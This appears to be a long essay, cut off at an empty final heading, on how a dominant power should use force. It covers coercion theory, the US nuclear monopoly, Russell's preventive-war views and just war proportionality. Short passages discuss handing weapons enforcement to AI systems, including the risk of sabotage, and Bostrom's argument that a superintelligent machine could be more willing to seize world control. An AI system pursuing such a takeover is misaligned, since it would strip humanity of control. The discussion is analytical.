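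Counts of conflicts worldwide don't settle the argument either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts conflicts that involve at least one government and cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It recorded about 50 in the early 1990s, a little over 30 around 2010, and 61 in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946. The low point came while the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, so wars can become less common worldwide even while the hegemon is constantly fighting. Wohlforth's supporters can argue that conflict spread as American dominance faded, while Monteiro's can reply that dominance never stopped it. A count of conflicts also gives a border clash the same weight as the wars in the Congo, which may have killed millions when American power was at its height.

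The evidence is better for the narrower claim that the hegemon itself fought a lot. Defense Priorities attributes this to safety as much as strength. Nobody threatened America's survival, so its wars were optional, and nothing outside the country discouraged it from starting them. In 1993, when Colin Powell was sceptical about intervening in Bosnia, Madeleine Albright asked him what the point was of having such a superb military if they couldn't use it. But a public with little at stake in a war soon tires of it, so the United States was often quick to start wars and unwilling to do what was needed to win them.

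### Why the weak refuse

These wars are puzzling, because if everyone knows that the hegemon would win, the weaker side should take the best deal it can get. Yet weak states often refuse. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it didn't. These cases involve coercion, so they don't directly test peaceful means, but they do show how weak states respond to strong ones.

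| Who made the threat | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

These comparisons don't show that power makes threats less effective. Weak states seldom threaten stronger ones without a good chance of success, while strong states can risk threats that may fail. Strong states may also get much of what they want without an explicit threat, and Sechser's data exclude those cases. He notes that Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, using different data, found that states with superior nuclear weapons won crises more often. But the figures show that a weak state can't be relied on to give way just because it would lose a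 war.

Part of the reason is that strong states ask for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* shows this with a variation on Fearon's model. As in the earlier example, the hegemon doesn't know whether its opponent is soft or tough. With a 0.8 chance of winning a war, it can safely demand 0.85 of the good, or it can gamble on 0.95, which only a soft opponent will accept. These numbers are invented to illustrate Sechser's reasoning. If the hegemon's losses from war would equal 0.25 of the good, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of a tough opponent is below 25%, but if they would equal just 0.05, it is worthwhile up to 50%. A more powerful state therefore takes bigger risks, and more of its threats fail, even though it does better on average.

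The other part is that giving in may lead to another demand. Suppose the hegemon may later claim a second good, which is worth half as much to the opponent after allowing for the chance that the claim is never made. If a soft opponent accepts the first demand, the hegemon learns that the opponent is soft and will demand 0.95 of the second good instead of 0.85. The opponent would then lose another 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so it will now fight rather than accept any first demand above 0.90. It hopes to appear tough by refusing some demands it would otherwise have accepted.

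Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a strong state could compensate its opponent for looking weak by demanding less or offering something in return. But he argues that the stronger a state is, the more likely it is to underestimate what looking weak would cost its opponent, and so to offer too little.

Finland in 1939 is his main example. Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His negotiators went over a map with the Finns, asking whether they would give up this island or that one. The Finns refused, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died. The Finns had good reason to suspect that he would demand more later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet troops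 in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

Matthew Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a simpler explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They think the target may resist because it expects the hegemon to threaten it again whether or not it concedes, rather than because it cares about looking tough. It would then gain nothing by giving up what it still has. Power makes a threat more believable, but it makes the promise to stop less believable, because a state that can easily win a war can easily threaten one again. They don't claim to know which effect is larger.

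They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Everyone read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier agreement to share other islands with Vietnam, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. People who thought China was stronger took its threats more seriously and trusted its assurances less. They trusted the assurances more if China had kept its word to Vietnam. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the descriptions caused these differences. But the survey is weaker evidence about real crises, since ordinary Americans imagining a dispute over islands have much less to lose than a small country's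 government.

Cebul and colleagues quote Tariq Aziz, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, complaining that the Americans might attack whether Iraq met 20% of the inspectors' demands or 70%. Whether or not Iraq was negotiating in good faith, it had little reason to believe that complying would save the government. In *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), Phil Haun blames demands of this kind for many American failures. A ruler who expects to lose his country or his life by giving in might as well risk a war.

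### Are American threats too cheap?

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain has a different explanation for why weak states defy the United States. In *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), a post introducing her book, she argues that its threats fail because carrying them out requires little sacrifice from Americans. The United States fights with volunteers, contractors and aircraft that can strike from a distance, and it borrows to pay for its wars, so most Americans hardly notice them. Its enemies therefore expect it to carry out a threat, but don't conclude that it cares much about winning.

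Suppose a bombing campaign would cost the United States 2 units. A government that valued its aim at 3 would be willing to threaten the campaign, and so would one that valued it at 100. The threat wouldn't help the target tell the two governments apart. If the campaign would cost 50, only the second government would be willing to go through with it, so a believable threat would show that the government was determined.

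Chamberlain found that, in international crises between 1945 and 2007, 55% of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, when it had become easier for the United States to use force. But these percentages are based on just 11 Cold War cases and eight later ones, and Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, calculates that a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 20% of the time. He also rejects three of her Cold War successes. For example, she counts a secret nuclear threat that supposedly made China accept an armistice in Korea in 1953, but there is no evidence that the Chinese ever received it. If the three are counted as failures, the Cold War figure falls to 27%, almost the same as the later one.

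Sechser also thinks her explanation is backwards. If using force were only a small burden for the United States, nobody would doubt that it could continue for as long as necessary. Amy Zegart has argued that drones make American threats more believable for this reason. Sechser thinks the burden is still too large. Bombing is a small burden for the United States, but occupying a country is a heavy one, and its enemies know that it would rather not. Gaddafi knew this because President Obama had said publicly that he wouldn't send ground troops to Libya.

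Sechser seems to be right, so the *h* in the rule depends on the aim. It may be 2 for destroying a radar station and 60 for making a hostile population obey a new government. A hegemon that looks only at the first number will start wars that it isn't willing to finish. Pfundstein Chamberlain similarly concludes in *Why Bombing the Houthis Won't Work* that the United States can't coerce its opponents with little effort. The American bombing of the Houthis in 2025 ended in a truce that protected American ships but not Israel, roughly what one would expect from a limited effort.

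Chamberlain also found no sign that states decide whether to comply by looking at how tough the United States was in past crises. If they don't, a hegemon doesn't need to fight over something unimportant just to show that it is willing to fight.

### Making restraint believable

Peaceful offers meet some of the same distrust as threats. A small country that comes to depend on a hegemon's market or protection may worry that the hegemon will later use this against it. The hegemon can reduce this worry by handing over money, lifting a tariff or withdrawing troops before it gets anything back. It can take that risk because being cheated would hurt it much less than it would hurt the small country. This only works for benefits that the hegemon can't easily take back, so giving money doesn't guarantee that it will keep a promise not to invade.

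Cebul and colleagues recommend that a hegemon build a reputation for restraint by keeping to agreements and not making new demands of those who comply. They cite Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and spent much of the next two decades reassuring the rest of Europe. But he was less restrained with France. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and the French never accepted the loss.

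A reputation like this takes years to build, and a single act can ruin it. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme after 2003, once he had received assurances that the United States wouldn't try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined the air campaign that helped overthrow him. There were humanitarian reasons to intervene, since his troops were advancing on Benghazi and he had threatened the rebels there. But any government that the United States now asks to disarm can point to what happened to him. A wise hegemon would have to include this damage to its reputation in *o* and in the lower *q* of its later negotiations.

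The Chinese philosopher Xunzi thought about trust between unequal states in the third century BC, when seven kingdoms were fighting for supremacy. He distinguishes rulers who seize land, rulers who win allies and rulers who win people. A ruler who seizes land has to hurt the people defending it, so they hate him, and he then has more to guard and fewer people willing to guard it. The ruler who wins allies, whom translators usually call the hegemon, keeps his agreements even when he would profit by breaking them. Above him is the true king, who governs so well that people in other states want to live under him and follow him willingly.

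Xunzi thought a true king needed an army to stop violence. His models, Tang and Wu, founded their dynasties by war, though he says the people they conquered welcomed them. His student Li Si objected that the state of Qin had been winning for four generations by doing whatever was expedient. Xunzi replied that Qin lived in constant fear that the other states would unite and crush it. Instead, Qin conquered them all by 221 BC, with Li Si as one of its leading ministers, but the dynasty collapsed about 15 years later. This supports Xunzi's warning that taking territory is easier than holding it. It doesn't show that a true king would have done better, and the stories about Tang and Wu are too old and too flattering to be good evidence.

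A good ruler can die or change his mind, so a weaker state may want something more durable than his character. The political scientist John Ikenberry suggests institutions. In *After Victory* (2001), he compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of a great war, he argues, can dominate the other states, withdraw, or agree to rules that limit its own freedom as well as theirs. Agreeing to rules means giving up some immediate gains, but the others then cooperate willingly, so the winner needs less coercion. The rules may still protect it after its power declines. Ikenberry's best example is the period after 1945, when the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and the institutions set up at Bretton Woods to manage the world economy. The allies had a say in these bodies and could also lobby in Washington, because American politics was open to them.

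In terms of the rule, a hegemon that binds itself accepts a higher *k* in return for a higher *q*. For the hegemon whose peaceful offers succeed only half the time, force is worth 48 and peaceful means are worth 50 − 5 = 45, if it is impartial. If binding itself raises *k* from 5 to 15 and *q* from 0.5 to 0.7, peaceful means are worth 70 − 15 = 55, so it would do best to limit its own power.

The strongest member of an institution can usually ignore it. The United Nations Charter didn't stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. The postwar allies also stayed close to Washington because they feared the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much the institutions reassured them. But a hegemon that ignores an institution can lose its allies' help. France and Germany refused to support the invasion of Iraq, and the United States had to pay for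 most of it, whereas its allies had covered nearly all of the cost of the Gulf War. Institutions probably give a hegemon more to lose by breaking its word, without making it impossible to do so.

A speculative proposal from 2026 would give enforcement to AI systems. The American states created a common enforcer when they formed a federal government, but rival great powers have never had one they all trusted. In principle, they could hand control of their weapons to AI systems that would follow agreed rules indefinitely. Each side's systems could check the other's, or the two sides could train a new system together. Countries might accept this even without complete trust if it seemed safer than war or falling hopelessly behind.

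This idea has serious problems. No one can yet examine an AI system's internal workings and predict how it will behave, and one side might secretly sabotage a system that both had helped to train. The agreement would also reflect how much power each side had when it signed, so a bad ruler in a strong position could make his advantage permanent. And countries that saw such a deal coming might go to war first to improve their terms.

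Rivals who are roughly equal each have a reason to accept an enforcer, because they have something to fear from each other. A state that already dominates the rest has much less reason to give up its weapons, and the others can't make it do so. If a hegemon wants other states to believe its promises, the best time to accept limits it can't remove is therefore probably before its lead is complete, while the others still have something to offer in return.

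## Why did the United States not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world?

In 1945 the United States was far ahead of every other state, but its lead was not yet complete. In its few years as the only nuclear power, it could have attacked the Soviet Union, threatened it into submission, or offered to put the bomb under international control. It tried the third option, failed, and let the monopoly run out. No state has come closer to having the chance to rule the world by force, so this case is the best historical evidence of what a hegemon might do with that chance.

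### Few bombs and few bombers

The monopoly was weaker than it looked because the United States had few bombs. The historian David Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Official figures released later give about 170 for 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. For most of the monopoly, the country had far fewer bombs than air force planners had wanted in September 1945, which was at least 123 in case of war with another great power. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought they were asking for too many.

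Delivering the bombs was just as hard. According to Rosenberg, each weighed about four and a half tonnes and took 39 men more than two days to assemble. Until the end of 1948, only about 30 aircraft could carry them. These couldn't fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so an attack depended on bases in other countries. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, no crew completed the mission as planned.

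Hardly anyone knew the size of the American nuclear stockpile. Even President Truman seems not to have learned it until April 1947, and people outside the government who called for using the monopoly had to guess.

### What an attack would have achieved

In May 1949 a committee of six officers under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of TROJAN, the war plan then in force. The plan began with atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that these attacks could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently.

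The committee didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the bombing would convince most of the population that Soviet propaganda was true, unite people and make them more willing to fight. It also expected that the Red Army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would slow it down later. It was reasonable to expect the Soviet Union to keep fighting, because it had done so against Germany while losing perhaps 27 million people, about ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing.

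Even this estimate assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had left the chances of delivery to another study. If half had arrived and done half the damage, Soviet industry would have lost only 15 to 20% of its capacity.

The committee also predicted that atomic bombing would set a pattern for all sides to use weapons of mass destruction and would make the problems after the war harder. The Joint Chiefs replied that the Soviets would use any such weapons they had in any case, and that nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects.

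Harmon and colleagues still concluded that in a war with the Soviet Union the advantages of using the bomb early "would be transcending," since nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. But TROJAN was a plan for a war started by Soviet aggression. The same estimates were discouraging for a war of conquest. The United States could have destroyed dozens of cities, but it would then have needed a huge army to occupy the Soviet Union and probably to retake Western Europe. It had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947.

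### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried a peaceful alternative first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his representative, presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. A country caught breaking the rules could not veto its punishment.

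Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says the plan failed because Stalin realised that America's friends on the Security Council could easily outvote him. It says the plan would have secured American dominance for a generation. Stalin's objection was fair, and some Americans also thought the clause on vetoes was a mistake. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, considered the clause unnecessary because a country caught building bombs would face other countries' hostility whatever the voting rules were.

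The order of the steps was at least as big an obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the inspections would also show the Americans what to bomb. The Soviets proposed that everyone ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection later. The United States would then have given up its advantage with no way of knowing whether Stalin was secretly building a bomb, as he was. This was a commitment problem, because neither side could guarantee that it would keep its promises once the other had gone first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

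In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have refused any terms. But the United States never made a more generous offer, so it never found out whether he would have accepted one. It proposed a peaceful arrangement under which it would have given up a great deal, but it asked the Soviet Union to take the first risk.

### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell later became famous for campaigning against nuclear weapons, but at this time he wanted the West to threaten war while it still had the monopoly. According to *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), he wrote to a friend on 1 September 1945 that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and set up a world empire. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating."

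Seven weeks later, in an article of 20 October, he made a similar proposal for a confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join, giving up its right to arm itself and make war. If it still refused after having time to think, he argued, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find."

Bertrand Russell at first expected the threat of war to be enough. In December 1947 he imagined the West telling Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you," and he was inclined to think that Russia would give way. By the following spring, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he was much less hopeful. In April 1948 he wrote that the best outcome would be an agreement to divide the world. He ranked an early war that America won second, a Russian victory third, and a draw last. In May he told Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, "I do not think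 the Russians will yield without war," but he still supported the ultimatum.

Russell's most notorious statement came in November 1948, while he was answering questions after a talk at Westminster School. If Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, he said, the choices were war before it had the bomb, a far more terrible war afterwards, or submission. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered half a century later that Russell had called for a nuclear attack. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, thinks Lawson forgot that the statement was conditional. In the talk itself, Russell had recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they couldn't win a war.

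Blitz describes Russell's policy as a threat meant to prevent war, and compares him to a policeman who warns a suspect of the death penalty to get a confession. Perkins calls it conditional preventive war, though he later wrote that he didn't much care about the label. The policy was coercive under either description. The policeman comparison works fairly well for 1947, when Russell expected the Russians to yield. It doesn't excuse his letter to Marseille, because there he expected the threat to lead to war, and making a threat with that expectation is very close to choosing war.

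Russell's case for an ultimatum depended heavily on how likely war was without one. Suppose that without an ultimatum there is a chance *m* of a later war that kills *N* people. With an ultimatum, there is a chance *r* that the Soviets refuse, which immediately starts a war that kills *n*. If the ultimatum ends the danger of a later war whether the Soviets yield or refuse, it saves lives on average when *rn* is less than *mN*. Take invented figures of 100 million for *N* and 10 million for *n*. In the early 1950s Russell put the odds of war at six to four, which makes *mN* 60 million, so the ultimatum looks better even if the Soviets are certain to refuse. If *m* is only 5%, *mN* is 5 million, and the ultimatum is worthwhile only if the Soviets are more likely to yield than refuse.

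So the argument depended less on whether Stalin would yield than on the estimates that a later war was likely and that an early one would be short and kill relatively few people. Russell couldn't have known how few bombs there were, and Perkins agrees with an earlier critic that Russell had his facts wrong about whether the United States could win. If the Red Army had overrun Western Europe and the early war had killed 40 million people, then with *m* at 5% the ultimatum would have been justified only if the chance of refusal was below one in eight.

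Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club condemned his recent statements on the subject by 28 votes to 8, according to Bone's *Two Letters on Preventive War*. Two weeks later, in his Nobel Prize lecture, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan, but in 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention." When the BBC asked him about the story in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

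In his autobiography, Russell blamed the denials on a bad memory. Perkins doubts this, because Russell's 1953 denial referred to the letter from two years earlier in which he had admitted what he was now denying. Perkins suspects that Russell was embarrassed about what he had written to Marseille and preferred to confess to the milder policy. Blitz thinks the early denials were accurate, since Russell had never publicly urged an immediate attack. He thinks Russell became confused later, when he accepted his critics' description of his views.

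### Von Neumann's remark

The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, seems to have gone further. His best-known remark on the subject is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reportedly added that if you said five o'clock, he would say one o'clock. Unlike Russell's ultimatum, this proposal gave the Soviets no way to avoid the attack.

The evidence that von Neumann said these words is thin. Blitz traces them through two later books to an obituary by Clay Blair, which *Life* magazine published after von Neumann died in 1957. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* says *Life* printed them in 1950, but that is apparently the year in which Blair said von Neumann was making the remark. So the quotation depends on one journalist, writing when von Neumann could no longer correct him. If Blair's date is right, von Neumann made the remark after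 the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

His general attitude is much better documented. At a Senate hearing in 1955, he described himself as a good deal more militaristic than most people. It's reasonable to believe he favoured attacking the Soviet Union, but not to rely on the exact words attributed to him.

Albert Einstein, no less brilliant than either man, wanted a world government as much as Russell did. In 1947 he proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, starting without it but letting it join later. Einstein and Russell agreed about the danger and the remedy, but only Russell was willing to threaten war. Their intelligence didn't lead them to the same answer, because they differed about how evil a regime had to be to justify war and about what would happen if everyone waited.

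### Why an advantage may go unused

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives five reasons why people who could take over the world might not do it. The first is that their goals may be bounded or non-aggregative. With a bounded goal, more success brings more satisfaction only up to a limit. Suppose a state holds a tenth of the world and can gamble on winning all of it, with ruin if it loses. If its satisfaction is proportional to its territory, it should take any gamble with more than a 10% chance of success. But if it values what it has at 0.9 and the whole world at 1, it needs a chance above 90%. A non-aggregative goal doesn't add up benefits across places or people. For example, a government that wants only to keep its own country free gains nothing by running ten others.

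People may also follow rules that don't maximise anything, such as stopping when things are good enough or never starting a war. They may be confused or uncertain, as the Harmon committee was about Soviet stocks of fuel and equipment. They may have trouble coordinating, because a group that seizes power has to fear its own members as well as outsiders. If 60% of a movement can exclude the other 40%, a faction within the 60% can then try the same. Finally, a takeover has harmful consequences, and Bostrom thinks the moral, political, economic and human consequences of conquering the world with nuclear weapons were too severe for the United States.

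He expects some of these restraints to be weaker for a superintelligent machine. As Dialogue Review explains his view, such a machine may be more willing to take a big risk for control of the world. It wouldn't have to worry about factions if it were a single coherent agent, and it might have technology that made a takeover much easier. Being more intelligent, it would presumably also be less confused. But its willingness to take risks would depend on its goals, since a machine with a bounded goal would be as cautious as the state that needs a 90% chance. And a system made of many copies working separately might have coordination problems.

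### Wisdom, weakness or conscience?

Some of the reasons Bostrom lists reflect well on the United States, and others don't. American restraint might have come from wisdom, conscience or weakness.

Military weakness explains American restraint well in the early years. With nine bombs, the United States couldn't have conquered the Soviet Union even if it had wanted to. Weakness explains less by 1950, when the Americans had almost 300 bombs and the Soviets only a handful. Yet even then NSC 68, a secret statement of American strategy, estimated that an atomic attack alone wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender or keep it from dominating most of Eurasia.

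*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that conscience was probably the most important reason, because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. NSC 68 supports this, since it warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive." In July 1948 Truman told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb wasn't a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Some officers did not share this aversion. According to History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006), General Orville Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter in 1950 that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week and thought he could explain it to Christ. The air force suspended him.

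But the same government that had moral objections to starting a war was willing to kill civilians once one had begun. It had firebombed Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it was ready to bomb 70 more cities if the Soviets attacked.

American restraint also reflected wisdom, most clearly that of the diplomat George Kennan. In 1947 he argued that the Soviet leaders believed history was on their side and were in no hurry, so the West could contain them patiently. He warned that open threats might leave them unable to back down without humiliation. Blitz regrets that Russell never answered Kennan. NSC 68 also judged that winning a preventive war would bring the United States little closer to winning the argument with communism, and that building a satisfactory international order afterwards would be hard.

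Some of the American restraint came from a mistake. In July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949. American leaders therefore felt less pressure to strike than they would have if they had known their monopoly would last only about another year. They also continued to use coercion. When Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through by road, but he also sent B-29 bombers to Britain to imply a nuclear threat, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

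American military weakness alone was probably enough to rule out conquest until at least 1948, and conscience kept the idea from being seriously considered after that. The evidence that wisdom was decisive is weaker. When several motives could each have produced the same decision, we can't tell from the decision which of them did. It's also hard to say what the United States would have done with a thousand bombs and reliable bombers in 1946.

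### Was Russell unlucky or wrong?

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable intervened, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of these happened, and UnHerd (2021) included divine providence and the strength of conservatism among the possible reasons.

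A more serious dispute arose in a 2026 online argument about whether AI will leave one power in control of the world's weapons. One side thought Russell's forecast had been reasonable, though he was perhaps 90% sure of it when the true chance was perhaps 50%. They thought he went wrong because he expected weapons to keep improving as fast as they had in his lifetime. Instead, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union found a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, so neither could hope to win a nuclear war. Critics answered that Russell had expected an atomic war as soon as the Soviets had enough bombs, whether or not weapons improved. They suggested that treaties limiting missile defences had also helped prevent war. Someone else proposed that American dominance around 2000 came close to the world government Russell had in mind, but it did not, since Russia and China still had nuclear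 weapons.

The outcome can settle only part of this. If the chance of one of Russell's three outcomes was really 90%, there was a 10% chance of what actually happened. If it was 50%, there was a 50% chance, and if it was 10%, there was a 90% chance. What happened is therefore five times as likely on the middle estimate as on Russell's, but only 1.8 times as likely on the lowest as on the middle one. It counts heavily against near-certainty, but it can barely distinguish a moderate risk from a small one. (Even this may be slightly generous, because nobody would be around to discuss the forecast if everyone had died.)

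Russell's list at Westminster School of an early war, a later war and submission left out a fourth possibility, a long and hostile peace. That is what happened, and the Soviet Union ended without a nuclear war. This shows that such a peace was possible, but not that waiting was the better choice in 1948, because nobody can observe what an ultimatum would have led to. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If he was anywhere near right, the men who let the monopoly lapse left their successors a very dangerous world, and luck had a good deal to do with its survival.

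## How much force should a hegemon use, and could it know?

During the Berlin blockade, Truman's options ranged from flying in coal to bombing 70 Soviet cities. He had to decide how much force to use as well as whether to use any, and a hegemon with better weapons has more levels of force to choose from. Just war theory, a long tradition of argument about when and how states may fight, limits the amount in two ways. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive compared with the relevant good achieved. Necessity rules out a use of force when a less harmful means would achieve the just aim well enough.

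### What counts for and against a war

Suppose that a war to remove a brutal dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, but that he would kill 100,000 if he stayed in power. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Hurka says that the relevant fact is the net saving of 90,000 lives. The size of the saving depends on what the war is compared with. Hurka sees a problem with the simplest comparison, which is with whatever the government would have done instead. A government that would otherwise have started a bloodier war could then count the smaller one as a saving. In an earlier article, *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), he compares war with doing nothing, or with carrying on as if the cause for war had never arisen.

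Hurka also argues there that a war's benefits can help to justify it only if they belong to a just cause. Ending the Depression doesn't count in favor of the Second World War, and faster scientific progress doesn't count either, because nobody may kill people for benefits like these. Some just causes, such as resisting aggression or stopping genocide, are enough to justify fighting. Others only add to the case once a cause of the first kind exists. Hurka compares this to criminal punishment. A court can't jail a man because he may commit a crime, but once he has committed one, it can take the danger of another into account. If disarming an enemy is only an additional reason, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the coalition of 1991 was entitled to disarm Iraq once Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

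This is a serious restriction for a hegemon, because few states will attack it and many of its wars will be attempts to stop others from becoming dangerous. On this view, Iran's uranium would not by itself justify bombing Iran. The restriction may be too strict, since a weapon that could kill a tenth of humanity seems very different from a reactor that might one day produce a few bombs. Hurka admits he can't find a principle behind his list of lesser causes.

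However, harms of every kind count against a war. A recession caused by the war counts, even though ending a recession wouldn't count in the war's favour. The rise in oil prices during the war with Iran therefore counts too.

Harm that depends partly on someone else's wrongdoing is harder to weigh. According to Hurka, the 1991 bombing of Iraq killed about 2,000 civilians at first, and many more died later because it had wrecked water plants. The Iraqi government could have prevented some of those later deaths by repairing the plants faster. If the enemy's wrongdoing always removed the attacker's responsibility, any state with a just cause could fight however it liked. NATO could have started a nuclear war over Czechoslovakia in 1968 and blamed the Soviet Union. Hurka rejects this view but leaves open whether the enemy's wrongdoing should reduce the attacker's responsibility somewhat. A hegemon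 should be wary of any such reduction, because its opponents can nearly always avoid a war by obeying, and it could then blame them for every death. If the attacker could foresee that Saddam Hussein wouldn't repair the plants, the resulting deaths were part of what it chose, even if others were also to blame.

Hurka's account is more permissive about soldiers. As he reads the usual rules, a state at war may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own, though he suspects there is a limit, perhaps in the thousands. Such a rule may be tolerable between equal armies, but an agent that gives full weight to everyone's losses couldn't accept it when one side risks a few pilots and the other risks thousands of conscripts who can't reach them.

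### Comparing every option

On a simple view of necessity, a man mustn't kill an attacker if he can stop her by breaking her leg. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Seth Lazar (2012) finds this view inadequate because it counts only the harm to the attacker. If shooting her in the leg might also injure a bystander, the man should aim at her arm instead. Harm to the bystander should also weigh more than the same harm to the attacker.

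The simple idea also leaves out what he can know. Suppose a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier between them. Lazar thinks killing her can still be necessary if he couldn't reasonably have known about the button. A hegemon with satellites, spies and a large diplomatic service has much less excuse for overlooking a less harmful option.

The options also differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose that disarming the attacker would only break her rib but has a 50% chance of success, while shooting her dead has a 90% chance. If the defender always had to choose the least harmful option with some chance of working, he would have to try disarming her even if that had only a 10% chance of success. If he could always choose the option most likely to work, he could kill her even if a less harmful option had an 85% chance. Lazar rejects both rules. He would compare every pair of options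 and ask whether the additional harm that one prevents justifies the additional harm it inflicts.

For example, suppose harm is measured in units that already allow for who gets hurt. An option that inflicts 15 units to prevent 14 fails the test of necessity if another would inflict 10 to prevent 10, because it inflicts five more units and prevents only four more. The test also compares each option with doing nothing, if that is possible, and this comparison is the test of proportionality. So force that passes the test of necessity is normally proportionate too, but proportionate force can be unnecessary.

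The philosopher Michael Walzer objects that if war had to be a last resort, nobody could ever fight, since there is always another diplomatic note to send. Hurka answers that a government should judge each alternative by its likely results, including the harm done if the alternative fails and the eventual war is bloodier. A hegemon therefore has to consider every serious alternative before it fights, but it doesn't have to try them all.

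Greater power makes this test harder to pass. Lazar doesn't make this point, but it follows from comparing all the options. Suppose that a weak state can submit to an invader, which prevents no harm, or fight, which inflicts 40 units of harm and prevents 60. Fighting passes the test because it prevents more harm than it inflicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* observes, last resort and proportionality become the same question when the only alternative is submission. Now suppose that a hegemon protecting the same state could also offer the invader a settlement with money and observers, which would inflict five units of harm and prevent 50. The same war now fails the test, because it would inflict 35 more units of harm than the settlement to prevent only ten more.

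Power can also make the test easier to pass by making force less harmful. If the hegemon's army could win the same war while inflicting only 15 units of harm, the war would cause ten more units of harm than the settlement and prevent ten more, so it would just pass. The rule for choosing between force and peace depended on the same two effects.

A hegemon has another kind of alternative because it can organise other people. Lazar imagines three people who, acting alone, could each survive only by killing an attacker, but who together could overpower all three attackers without killing anyone. If the group is responsible for what its members do, killing is unnecessary. A hegemon can often arrange that sort of cooperation, which is often beyond the ability of small states.

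Lazar thinks doubt makes the necessity requirement stricter. If the threat might be justified, or the targets might have done nothing to make them liable to attack, then harming them is worse and stopping them is less important. In an extreme case, the defender should surrender or resist nonviolently, even if that probably won't work. Soldiers usually have more of these doubts than someone fighting off a mugger, so Lazar concludes that war needs a more permissive standard than self-defence, because otherwise hardly any war would be justified. A contingent pacifist would keep the stricter standard and accept that hardly any war is justified.

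### The best amount

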